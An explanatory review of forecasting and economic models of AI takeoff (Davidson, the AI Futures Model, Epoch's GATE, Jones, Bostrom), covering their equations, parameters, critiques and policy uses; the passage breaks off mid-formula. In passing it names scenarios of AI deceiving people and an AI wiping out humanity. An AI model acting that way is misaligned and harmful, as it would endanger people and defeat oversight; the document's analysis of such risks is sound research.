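| Input after the world wakes up | Default |
|---|---|
| World spending on AI chips | Doubles about every 3 years |
| Share of those chips in the largest training run | Grows 72% a year until it reaches a cap |
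| Yearly spending on chip research | Grows 17% a year |
| Operations per dollar | 5 doublings per doubling of cumulative research spending |
| Cumulative spending on algorithm research | Grows 25% a year |
| Quality of algorithms | 1.25 doublings per doubling of cumulative research spending |

These rates compound continuously, so 72% a year means roughly doubling. Davidson also describes the share as tripling each year, but his totals fit the lower figure. Without automation, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share is rising and 0.4 afterwards. If the rising share supplies one of the four orders of magnitude, the other three take about eight years (3 ÷ 0.4).

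With a more careful treatment of delays and bottlenecks, this becomes twelve years, which automation then shortens to five. In a Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 runs, the median was three years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median is lower than five partly because Davidson threw out combinations of inputs that implied AI was already automating more of the economy than it was. Many of those combinations had a large gap and a low training requirement, so removing them lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

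The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's method gave with the same beliefs about training requirements. Davidson's personal median for takeoff was also three years, but his 80% range was wider, from 0.3 to 20 years. He allowed for sudden jumps in capability and for delays in putting AI to use, both of which the equations leave out. He also expected AI to go from AGI to superintelligence in less than a year, because AGI could increase the work going into better algorithms more than tenfold.

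### Which inputs matter most

Davidson moved each parameter from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The training requirement had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the gap. The next largest effects came from the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, the returns to algorithm research, and how much easier AI research is to automate than other work.

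A low training requirement speeds up takeoff for two reasons. First, the gap cannot be larger than the distance from today's systems to AGI. Second, if that distance is short, the largest training run will still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff starts, so developers can expand it quickly. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033. The result depends most on the training requirement and the size of the gap, and nobody had measured either.

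For a given AGI requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI earlier. If AGI needs 10^36 operations and the gap is six orders of magnitude instead of four, AI reaches the 20% level at 10^30 operations instead of 10^32. Useful AI then arrives sooner and has longer to speed up the research that leads to AGI.

### Entering a policy

A user of the model can represent a tax on chips as slower growth in chip spending, and a legal limit on training as a lower cap on the largest training run. Davidson's defaults allow spending on that run to grow to about 1% of world output, though in the model AGI usually arrives before spending reaches that level.

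Davidson's simpler calculation, which leaves out automation, gives a rough estimate of the effect of limiting the share of chips used in the largest training run. If governments froze that share at the start of takeoff, the slower sources of growth would have to close the whole gap. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, closing a gap of 4 would take 10 years instead of 7.5. If governments instead held the share down for years beforehand and lifted the limit just as takeoff began, developers might have two orders of magnitude of room to expand instead of one. Effective compute would then grow at about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year throughout, and takeoff would last 5.6 years, so a temporary limit can postpone takeoff but also make it faster.

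Developers could also get around a limit on training by letting the trained system think for longer. In Davidson's example, a training run is ten times too small for AGI, and the developers make up for it by giving the system 100 times the thinking time. He thought this tradeoff could lower the training requirement by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and it brought his best-guess date forward by about five years. A limit on all computing power would be harder to evade this way than a limit on training runs.

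Davidson's model does not include safety research. It can estimate when AI could automate 30% of research but, as Davidson acknowledges, not when AI could deceive people or would kill everyone if misaligned. To compare a limit on training with a grant for alignment research, a funder needs a separate estimate of how risk depends on takeoff speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grant removes 2.4 points of risk and that a limit of equal cost lengthens takeoff by 2.5 years. If each extra year removes 0.8 points, the limit removes 2 points and the grant is better. If each extra year removes 1 point, the limit removes 2.5 points and is better than the grant.

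### Displaced workers and crowded laboratories

One reviewer objected to the assumption that displaced workers move straight to the tasks AI can't do. Some would need retraining, some would take worse jobs and some would stop working. A company might also replace an employee with a program that does the job worse but costs far less, so output on automated tasks would fall. The reviewer suggested that automating half of all tasks might multiply output by 1.5 instead of 2, leaving less money for chips and research in each cycle of automation.

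Davidson had already listed the instant movement of workers as a limitation. He agreed that his assumptions about output were aggressive and unrealistic, but doubted that they changed the results much, because the share of output that people invest matters more than the total. Lowering output by a quarter directly reduces chip spending by only about 0.12 orders of magnitude, compared with a gap of four. The effect could be larger if the same losses apply to research, where they compound, and Davidson accepted that the results would change a lot if investors were slower to respond.

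The reviewer also thought that Davidson had underestimated how much researchers reduce each other's productivity, since competing companies and countries duplicate work. The playground raises research effort to the power 0.7, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.7, or about 1.6. The reviewer cited estimates for machine learning of around 0.1, at which doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 7%. With the playground's default settings, this change moved full automation from 2040 to 2045. Another user tried it with different settings and got a delay of two or three years.

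Davidson replied that data on research spending exaggerate the penalty. When a field expands, salaries rise and the average quality of recruits falls, but each extra copy of an AI is as good as the last. He added that a severe penalty would make AGI's arrival more abrupt, because developers could run fewer copies at higher speed. With an exponent of 0.1, a hundred AIs working in parallel make progress only 1.6 times as fast as one, while a single AI that thinks a hundred times faster could be a hundred times as productive if it doesn't have to wait for experiments. So the objection supports later dates more strongly than it supports a slow takeoff.

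### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces Davidson's most influential guess, the training requirement, with an extrapolation from tests of AI systems. The group, which includes Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, is best known for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. A user of the model decides what time horizon would amount to an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff, and the model extrapolates the trend in time horizons to find the effective compute required to reach it.

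Coding is only part of AI research, so the model includes a second skill, "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Automated coding lets a company build experiments faster, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable. When AI matches the best human researchers in taste as well, it becomes a "Superhuman AI Researcher", and the company no longer needs human researchers. The last stage runs from that point to superintelligence.

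The speed of that stage depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With the median parameters, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before. If the first doubling took a year, ten would take about 26 years. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in 17%, it takes at most 0.7 times as long. At 0.7, if the first doubling again took a year, an unlimited number would fit into 3.3 years, so progress would continue until something outside the formula stopped it. Growing supplies of chips make takeoff faster in all of these cases.

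Unlike Davidson's model, this one leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Largely because of these omissions, Lifland raised the probability of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from the model's 43% to 60%.

The December 2025 version also shows how much a forecast can depend on the equations. With Lifland's median parameters, the expected date of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the group's model for *AI 2027* to December 2031. About two of the five years came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can automate all coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Another year came from including the chips needed for experiments, and another from slower projected growth in chips and staff. The remaining year came from revised parameters, with only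 about seven months of it due to slower progress on METR's tests than the group had expected.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests whether the extra detail is necessary. Its model has 8 parameters instead of 33, and the median date it gives for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. It predicts very powerful AI without assuming that AI fully automates coding or surpasses people in research taste. The broad forecast therefore depends less on those two assumptions, but both models still assume that computing power keeps growing and algorithms keep improving.

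### How the forecasts moved in 2026

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had been growing faster than expected, so both shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This required horizon is a judgement, whereas the doubling time is estimated from noisy measurements.

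In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled predicting in January that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, up from about 5 for the previous leader. The test already had too few long tasks left to challenge the newest systems, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

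In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of the speed-up method, the part of the speed-up above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the speed-up needed at 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives an arrival date in the spring of 2028.

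The starting speed-up is uncertain. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found a speed-up between 1.04 and 1.2, and a survey of Anthropic staff whose average answer was 4. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff, in turn, may overrate their employer's product. If the true figure were 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest possible, the same calculation would give the spring of 2030.

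All three methods gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have favoured values that confirmed what they already believed. The August version also simulates the leading company's training run explicitly, so users can test policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. The published forecasts assume that nobody slows development.

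By November, the group had shortened its forecasts again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and had guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. They published quickly and warned of possible errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the conclusion. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at only 50%. METR's rough estimate for a single company had led the group to reverse much of the delay that better equations had added to its forecasts eleven months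 earlier.

### Davidson's inputs after three years

Both computing power and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, his chosen settings gave AGI in 2040, and updating them with newer data moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. His original simulation gave a 10% chance of full automation by mid-2029 and a 20% chance by late 2032, so the updated dates are toward the early end of his original range.

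Part of the error came from Davidson's assumption that algorithms for training AGI had been doubling in efficiency every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular fields suggested doubling every one to two years. He called the assumption conservative and calculated that a more aggressive one would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

The wake-up threshold also looks too high. Davidson estimated that automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion a year to world output, so reaching the 6% threshold would add about $3 trillion. At the end of 2025, the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year. Revenue understates what AI could do if everyone used it, but the difference is more than a hundredfold. Yet computing power had already outpaced his forecast. Investors seem to have acted on what they expected AI to do, before it had automated close to 6%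 of the economy.

Lifland and colleagues take METR's November estimate to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In Davidson's formula for research, that speed-up corresponds to automating between 16% and 41% of tasks, depending on how many copies of the AI are at work. If chips for experiments were scarce, the same speed-up would require more automation. Davidson's takeoff begins when AI can do 20% of tasks in the whole economy, and he had suggested that by then it might be doing about 40% of research tasks. The top of the range would therefore put Anthropic's research close to the start of his takeoff.

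## Epoch's GATE model of AI and the economy

In March 2025, Epoch AI introduced the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, which includes a decision that Davidson's takeoff model leaves out: how much to spend on AI. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) describes three modules that form a loop. Investment buys computing power, which automates tasks. Automation raises output, part of which goes back into investment. As with Davidson's model, anyone can change the settings in an online playground.

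### From investment to effective compute

The first module tracks C, the world's stock of effective compute. With the default rate of wear, it changes each year as follows:

change in C = (growth rate of S) × C − 0.3C + (value of new hardware × H × S)

H is the number of operations a dollar of hardware can perform in a year, starting at about 10^18, and S is software efficiency, starting at 1. Better algorithms improve every chip already in use (the first term), while better chip designs improve only new purchases (the last term). The middle term removes 30% of the stock a year, an estimate taken from chip failures in one American supercomputer.

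Software efficiency initially grows by 70% a year and hardware efficiency by 27.5%. Each growth rate is proportional to research spending raised to the power 0.14, so ten times the spending makes progress 38% faster. Progress slows as each efficiency nears a ceiling that the user sets.

Buying hardware in a hurry costs extra, because chip factories take years to build. If g is the hardware bought in a year as a share of the existing stock, the default settings multiply its ordinary price by

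((1 + 2g)^4 − 1) / 8g

Adding half the existing stock in a year costs nearly four times the ordinary price, and doubling the stock costs ten times the ordinary price. Erdil and colleagues assumed a fourth power because they had used a square for ordinary capital, such as machinery, and thought chips must be harder to scale up.

### From compute to automated tasks

The second module lines up all the tasks in the economy from the easiest to automate to the hardest. With the default settings, the share that AI can do is

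share = 10% + 90% × (log₁₀ X − 30.5) / 6

where X is the capability of the best AI system, measured in effective operations. The share stays at 10% until X reaches 10^30.5 and is 100% from 10^36.5 upwards, so each factor of ten in between automates another 15% of tasks. The upper figure comes from Cotra's 2020 report, which was also Davidson's source, so GATE shares the weakest number in his model.

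As in Davidson's model, longer thinking can make up for less training, so X can be larger than the training run. By default, thinking time can rise by a factor of up to 100,000, which has the same effect as a training run about 300 times larger. The first newly automated tasks therefore need a run of about 10^28 effective operations. The largest run at the start of the simulation is 5 × 10^25, but the world's usable AI chips can perform 10^28 operations a year. Somebody who controlled all the chips could reach the threshold in about a year by using them all for a single run.

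GATE assigns the compute left over from training to "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is the compute assigned to that task divided by the compute needed to produce one worker's output. That requirement rises from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip when Epoch built the model, performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year. On a task 30% of the way from the easiest to the hardest, one H100 would do the work of about 60,000 people, provided the training run was large enough for the task. If the training run was 100 times too small, each digital worker would need 10,000 times as much compute, and the chip would replace only six people. On the hardest task, replacing one person would take more than 30 chips, even after a large enough training run.

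Little evidence supports any of these requirements. Erdil and colleagues based the lowest on a 1990s program that read handwritten characters and the highest on an estimate of the computation in a human brain.

### From automation to output

The third module is a standard model of economic growth with digital workers added. Its main equation is

output = A × W^0.65 × K^0.35

K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, and A is the general level of technology. W is the combined labour of people and digital workers across all tasks. As in Davidson's model, the tasks that still need people act as a bottleneck. The strength of the bottleneck depends on one parameter, whose default value of −0.65 comes from published estimates for whole economies.

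Under this equation, partial automation can raise output only by a limited amount. The table shows the maximum increase in output, compared with an economy without AI, if digital workers are unlimited and capital stays fixed.

| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers move to other tasks | Displaced workers stop working |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 3.1 times | 2 times |
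| 90% | 45 times | 10 times |

GATE's default is Davidson's assumption that displaced workers move to other work immediately. Users can instead assume that these workers never work again, but cannot choose anything in between.

A stays constant, so AI never invents a better drug or a cheaper way to build houses. It raises output only by adding workers. Erdil and colleagues say this may make their growth figures too low. They left out such inventions partly because growth would then often become infinite, which their method cannot handle.

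### A planner who maximises consumption

Somebody in the model has to decide how much to invest. Epoch gave that job to an imagined planner who controls the entire world economy. Each year, the planner divides output between consumption, AI hardware, research on chips, research on software, and ordinary capital, and divides compute between training and digital workers. The goal is to maximise

∫ e^(−0.0475t) × u(c) dt, where u(c) = (1 − c^−0.45) / 0.45

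Here c is consumption per person, and 0.0475 is a 5% discount rate minus 0.25% for population growth. The curve u(c) flattens as people get richer, so when consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth only 37% as much as before.

Even so, the planner will give up a lot to get rich sooner. If today's consumption is 1, consuming a quarter less for a year lowers utility on this curve by 0.31, and consuming ten times as much for a year raises it by 1.43. If full automation raises consumption tenfold, having it one year earlier makes up for nearly five years of consuming a quarter less. If that year is a decade away, discounting reduces the five years to about three.

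A program starts with a guess at the whole plan and keeps adjusting it in whichever direction raises the total. Like Cook and Corlouer's program, it can miss the best plan. In the playground's documentation, Epoch AI warns of such errors and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result still appears. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an Epoch AI researcher describes the method as "some clunky variant of gradient descent" and says the add-ons can make the simulation especially unstable.

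### Predicted and actual investment

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the best plan is to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. In the default run, the world economy then grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% requires automating 50% to 70% of them.

Three months earlier, in its announcement of the model, also titled *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI had given slightly lower figures for the default run, an immediate 20% of world output and nearly $20 trillion a year. It called these figures unrealistic. Epoch also reported the more general finding that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time.

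| AI investment | Amount per year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate of actual spending on computing, 2024 | $200 billion | 0.2% |
| GATE's default plan for 2025 | $25 trillion | 24% |
| The same plan with spillovers and uncertainty | about $16 trillion | 15% |

The default plan for 2025 is $25 trillion, 125 times what companies spent on computing in 2024. Stargate, the $500 billion infrastructure project that OpenAI announced, would be 2% of the plan even if the companies spent it all in one year. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the AI boom had doubled computing infrastructure's share of American output by June 2026. But if world spending had quadrupled from its 2024 level to $800 billion, it would still have been only about 3% of the plan.

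GATE's equations give 23% growth in 2027 if the world spends a quarter of its output on AI from 2025 onwards, but actual spending was lower. Potlogea and Ho thought that much growth was extremely unlikely anyway. Epoch AI's documentation says that all of GATE's outputs are conditional on its assumptions and are not Epoch's forecasts. Epoch AI recommends using the model to study broad patterns, such as investment arriving well before the income it generates.

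### Why the plan is so large

Potlogea and Ho attribute most of the result to how much full automation would be worth. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every task would capture much of that. If spending an extra $25 trillion brought full automation forward by one year, the gain would be roughly one year of those wages. At a 5% discount rate, that gain would cover the spending even if full automation was almost 14 years away.

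In the default run, the planner also knows that full automation is possible and exactly how much compute it requires. A real investor has to consider that the technology might stall, or that a competitor or a government might take the profits.

The steep cost of buying chips quickly does little to discourage the planner. With the published formula and default starting stock, raising hardware spending a hundredfold, from $200 billion to $20 trillion, buys only about four times as much hardware in the first year. The planner still spends the money because automating paid work is so valuable and nothing else in the model stands in the way. The model assumes that digital workers need no robots, even for physical tasks, that companies reorganise around them immediately, and that training never runs short of data.

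GATE leaves out another obstacle that could matter as AI approaches full automation. Erdil and colleagues cite research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Full automation needs 10^36.5 effective operations, of which longer thinking can supply a factor of 300 and better software a factor of 10,000 by default. The remaining 10^30 must be actual computation in one training run, which is within the range where the limit might apply.

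Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason for the gap between the plan and actual spending. The possible reasons they list include fear of regulation or punitive taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and investors' habit of expecting the future to resemble the past. They also say investors may see something wrong with the model. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The evidence is weak, because the gap could also mean that the returns from AI are smaller, further away or harder to capture than GATE assumes, and the model can't distinguish these explanations from a mistake by investors.

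### Adding spillovers and uncertainty

Two add-ons make the planner behave more like real investors. The first accounts for spillovers. When one company discovers a better algorithm, others copy it, so the company that paid for the research gets only part of the benefit and does less research than would be best for everyone. GATE represents this with an "R&D wedge", a number by which the planner divides research spending when estimating its effect. The planner makes one plan from this mistaken estimate and never corrects it.

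Potlogea and Ho set the wedge to 10 and found that investment in 2025 barely changed. The equations suggest this is because the wedge applies only to research, not to buying chips, and because research progress depends on spending to the power 0.14. A planner who counts only a tenth of the spending therefore expects progress to be just 28% slower. Epoch AI explains in the playground that a wedge of 5 cuts research investment by a fifth, which is similarly mild. So the result does not show that spillovers are unimportant to real investors, who may also fail to capture most of the value of the AI systems they build and run.

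The second add-on makes the planner uncertain how far automation can go. Potlogea and Ho gave a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could eventually do them all. With the wedge also turned on, the model's investment in 2025 fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still around 80 times actual spending in 2024.

In this add-on, Erdil and colleagues require the true path to reach full automation, so the planner's doubts are always mistaken. The planner learns that the pessimistic theory was wrong once automation passes 30% of tasks. A user can therefore study how doubt delays investment, but not what happens if the world invests trillions of dollars and AI stalls at 30%.

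With both add-ons turned on and displaced workers unable to change jobs, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it still exceeds 30% around full automation. Potlogea and Ho had expected these obstacles to slow growth more, and concluded that very fast growth was possible in a wider range of cases than they had thought. They said that confident sceptics and confident believers were both probably wrong. The finding is about what happens once AI can do the tasks, and none of the add-ons makes it less likely that AI will eventually be able to do them.

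### Benzell and Fradkin's objections

In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Reading the paper hardly changed their minds. Benzell reasoned that perhaps a quarter of all work could be automated without new physical equipment, so AI would have to take over nearly all of that work within two years. Both thought very powerful AI might well arrive soon, but they doubted that output could respond so fast.

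They also tested the playground. In the model, automation happens over the last part of the distance in compute between current systems and full automation. Fradkin reduced that part from 55% of the distance to 40%, and the growth surge moved from 2027 to 2028 because automation then started at a training run about 40 times larger. He found it suspicious that a number nobody knows could move the results so much. Benzell entered the most pessimistic compute requirement the playground accepts, 10^41 operations, and still got 10% growth in 2030. He thought a planning tool should at least be able to produce a future in which AI does not take off.

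That test is relevant to Potlogea and Ho's claim that fast growth is a robust result. A result that appears under every setting a model permits may be robust, or it may come from an assumption that all those settings share. Every setting of GATE assumes that enough compute will automate every task.

Benzell also objected to the model's single number for bottlenecks, which makes every pair of tasks equally hard to substitute. He thought users should assume strong bottlenecks, because the few tasks that nothing can replace hold an economy back. Potlogea and Ho had tried stronger bottlenecks and found they usually did not prevent a surge. But their tests kept the bottleneck constant over time, and Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that it would probably change. For example, AI that drafts contracts might make experienced lawyers more productive for some years and then replace them.

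His main complaint was about the planner. Several companies are racing to build the same systems, so much of their training is duplicated, and he suggested dividing the training figures by five. Governments can also raise or lower investment by running deficits or launching a national AI project. He wanted users to be able to enter the share of output that the world saves, and says he told Besiroglu so a year before the model came out. Users could then have entered actual spending, and the growth figures would have been for a world closer to the real one.

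Fradkin noted that critics could also call GATE too cautious, since AI in the model never improves technology outside computing. Both economists valued it mainly as a way for AI researchers and economists to state their assumptions to each other. Benzell said it was "not quite a practical tool yet".

### Comparing policies without a term for catastrophe

Erdil and colleagues say researchers could use GATE to study subsidies or taxes for AI research, taxes on hardware, and caps on large training runs. The wedge can stand in for a research tax or subsidy. The paper lists no adjustable parameter for a hardware tax or training cap, so researchers would have to add those to the equations. Benzell wanted a direct control for how much a government speeds up or slows down AI.

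For example, if governments capped training runs at 10^28 actual operations, better software could still multiply a run's effect by up to 10,000 and longer thinking by about 300. Capability would then peak at about 10^34.5 effective operations, enough to automate 70% of tasks. GATE could estimate when the world would reach that level and how much consumption it would lose by stopping there. A funder could use those figures as the cap's economic cost.

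But GATE cannot show a benefit from the cap. In the default run, the planner can choose any size of training run, and it picks the plan with the highest total. A cap only removes options, so it can lower that total or leave it unchanged, but not raise it. If a capped run had a higher total, the program would have failed to find the best plan in the default run. Epoch uses the same logic to check the program, by testing whether a deliberately simple plan ever beats the full one. The total also depends only on consumption, so it would not count the benefit of preventing a disaster.

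The wedge has a similar bias. Companies that ignore the benefits of their research to others may also ignore the harm it does, and Potlogea and Ho write that their case for more investment has to be weighed against such harms. If the harms exceed the benefits to others, companies do too much research and the wedge should be below 1, but the playground accepts only values from 2 to 20. Even a value below 1 would not capture the harms, because the extra research would still appear in the model only as faster growth.

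An invented example shows how a term for catastrophe could change the answer. Suppose the planner's total is 100 without a cap and 96 with one, and a catastrophe counts as zero. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% without the cap, the expected total is 90. A cap that reduces the risk to 5% raises the expected total to 91.2 (96 × 0.95), but one that reduces it only to 8% lowers the total to 88.3. The cap is worth having only if it brings the risk below 6.25%. GATE could supply the 96, but the risks with and without the cap would have to come from another model or from expert judgement.

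The researcher would also have to decide how much better survival is than extinction. Adding a constant to u(c) never changes the planner's choices when everyone is certain to survive, so Epoch didn't need to consider its value. When people might die, the constant can change those choices. If it adds 100 to both totals, they become 200 and 196, and the cap that reduces the risk to 8% gives an expected total of 180.3, compared with 180 without the cap. The cap is now slightly better, although its effects on risk and consumption haven't changed. Economic models that include extinction risk have to set this constant explicitly.

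## Jones's and Bostrom's models of how much to spend and how long to wait

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built models in which AI might kill everyone, so society has to weigh wealth against survival. The planner in GATE never faces that choice because nobody in that model can die. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In 2025 he asked how much it should spend to reduce that risk, and in 2026 Nick Bostrom asked how long it should wait for AI to become safer.

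### Trading growth for survival

In Jones's first model, a society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that, if people survive, their standard of living then stays the same forever.

The choice depends on how much people value a year of life. Jones takes a typical American figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average person's consumption of $40,000. The society should run the AI until

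value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 10, so people should keep running the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. With a 2% risk, it is 5. People already value a year of life at more than five times their consumption, so they should not run the AI at all. The break-even risk is about 1.7% a year. Jones says that his 1% and 2% figures are "completely made up".

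How soon people reach the stopping point depends on γ, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. These are the results for a 1% yearly risk:

| γ | Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Years of AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

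GATE's default curve has a γ of 1.45. In Jones's model, that would give about nine years of AI and a total risk of 8%.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at the moment people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With γ at 2, a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 on his scale, and a year of infinite consumption is worth only 7. Adding up all future years, and discounting the later ones, gives these totals:

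| What AI brings if it goes well | Value of the future | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 325 | |
| 10% growth | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 350 | 7.1% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 458 | 29% |
| Half the death rate and no extra growth | 438 | 26% |

The highest acceptable risk is the one that makes the gamble worth exactly as much as having no AI. For 10% growth, it is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. (The last row follows from Jones's equations but is not one of his cases.) Nearly all of the increase to 29% comes from the lower death rate. The ceiling of 7 limits the value of extra wealth but not of extra years of life, and Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as "in the same units". With γ close to 1, there is effectively no ceiling, and the acceptable risk is 35% for 10% growth and 93% for infinite consumption.

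Jones reasons that an AI able to speed up growth so much would surely improve medicine too. He has no estimate of how far death rates would fall, so he assumes they would halve. This assumption raises the acceptable risk about sixfold when γ is 2 and fourteenfold when γ is 3.

He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse would set the limits lower. He leaves out safety research and delay, either of which might reduce the risk before people have to decide. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* added both, along with economic growth without AI, which reduces what people lose by stopping. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the program behind his table of best pauses had found plans that were better than similar ones but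 not necessarily the best overall. After the correction, a pause was sometimes the best choice.

### How much to spend

Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) uses the same value of $10 million per life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of American output per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of output a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. By the same calculation, avoiding that risk was worth $30,000 a person.

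The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. How much to spend depends on what each extra dollar achieves, and the usual economic rule is to continue until the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of safety:

$10 million × (fall in the risk of death from one more dollar per person) = $1

Another $1,000 per person is therefore worth spending if it lowers the risk by at least 0.01 percentage points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first $1,000 removes 0.05 points, the second 0.02 and the third 0.005. These reductions are worth $5,000, $2,000 and $500, so the best amount to spend is $2,000. If safety work were ten times less effective, even the first $1,000 would buy a reduction worth only $500, and the best amount would be zero. Removing the whole 1% risk would still be worth $100,000, but nobody would know how to do it. The best amount would also be zero if the risk were ten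 times smaller and each $1,000 removed the same share of it as before.

Jones simulated spending under different assumptions about the risk and about how well mitigation works. *preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter, gives some of the results for a danger that lasts ten years:

| Assumption | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|
| Main case, in which mitigation halves the risk | About four times the US defence budget |
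| Half the initial risk | 8.3% of output |
| Mitigation cuts the risk by 20% instead of half | 5.9% of output |
| Later generations also count | 29.5% of output |

In most of the cases Jones considered, spending at least 1% of output a year was worthwhile even without counting future generations. For the United States, 1% is about $300 billion, nearly four thousand times the $80 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI risk in 2021. Researchers' results with $80 million are a poor guide to what they would achieve with $300 billion, because there may not be enough good projects or trained people to use the larger sum. The single funder in Cook and Corlouer's model had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

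The effectiveness figure also has to cover very different dangers. According to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, Jones's two worst cases are a person using AI to create something like a lethal virus and an AI that wipes out humanity by itself. Restricting access to a powerful model would help with the first but might do nothing about the second. A government could not work out from a total of 5% of output how to divide the money between them.

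### How long to wait

Besides spending money, a society can improve safety by delaying AI while research continues, but people go on dying of other causes in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates the best delay for people alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives a longer expected life when

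(1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then supposes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Before launch, 2.5% of people die each year (1 in 40), and afterwards about 0.07% do (1 in 1,400). The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(2.5% − 0.07%) ÷ (2.5% + k)

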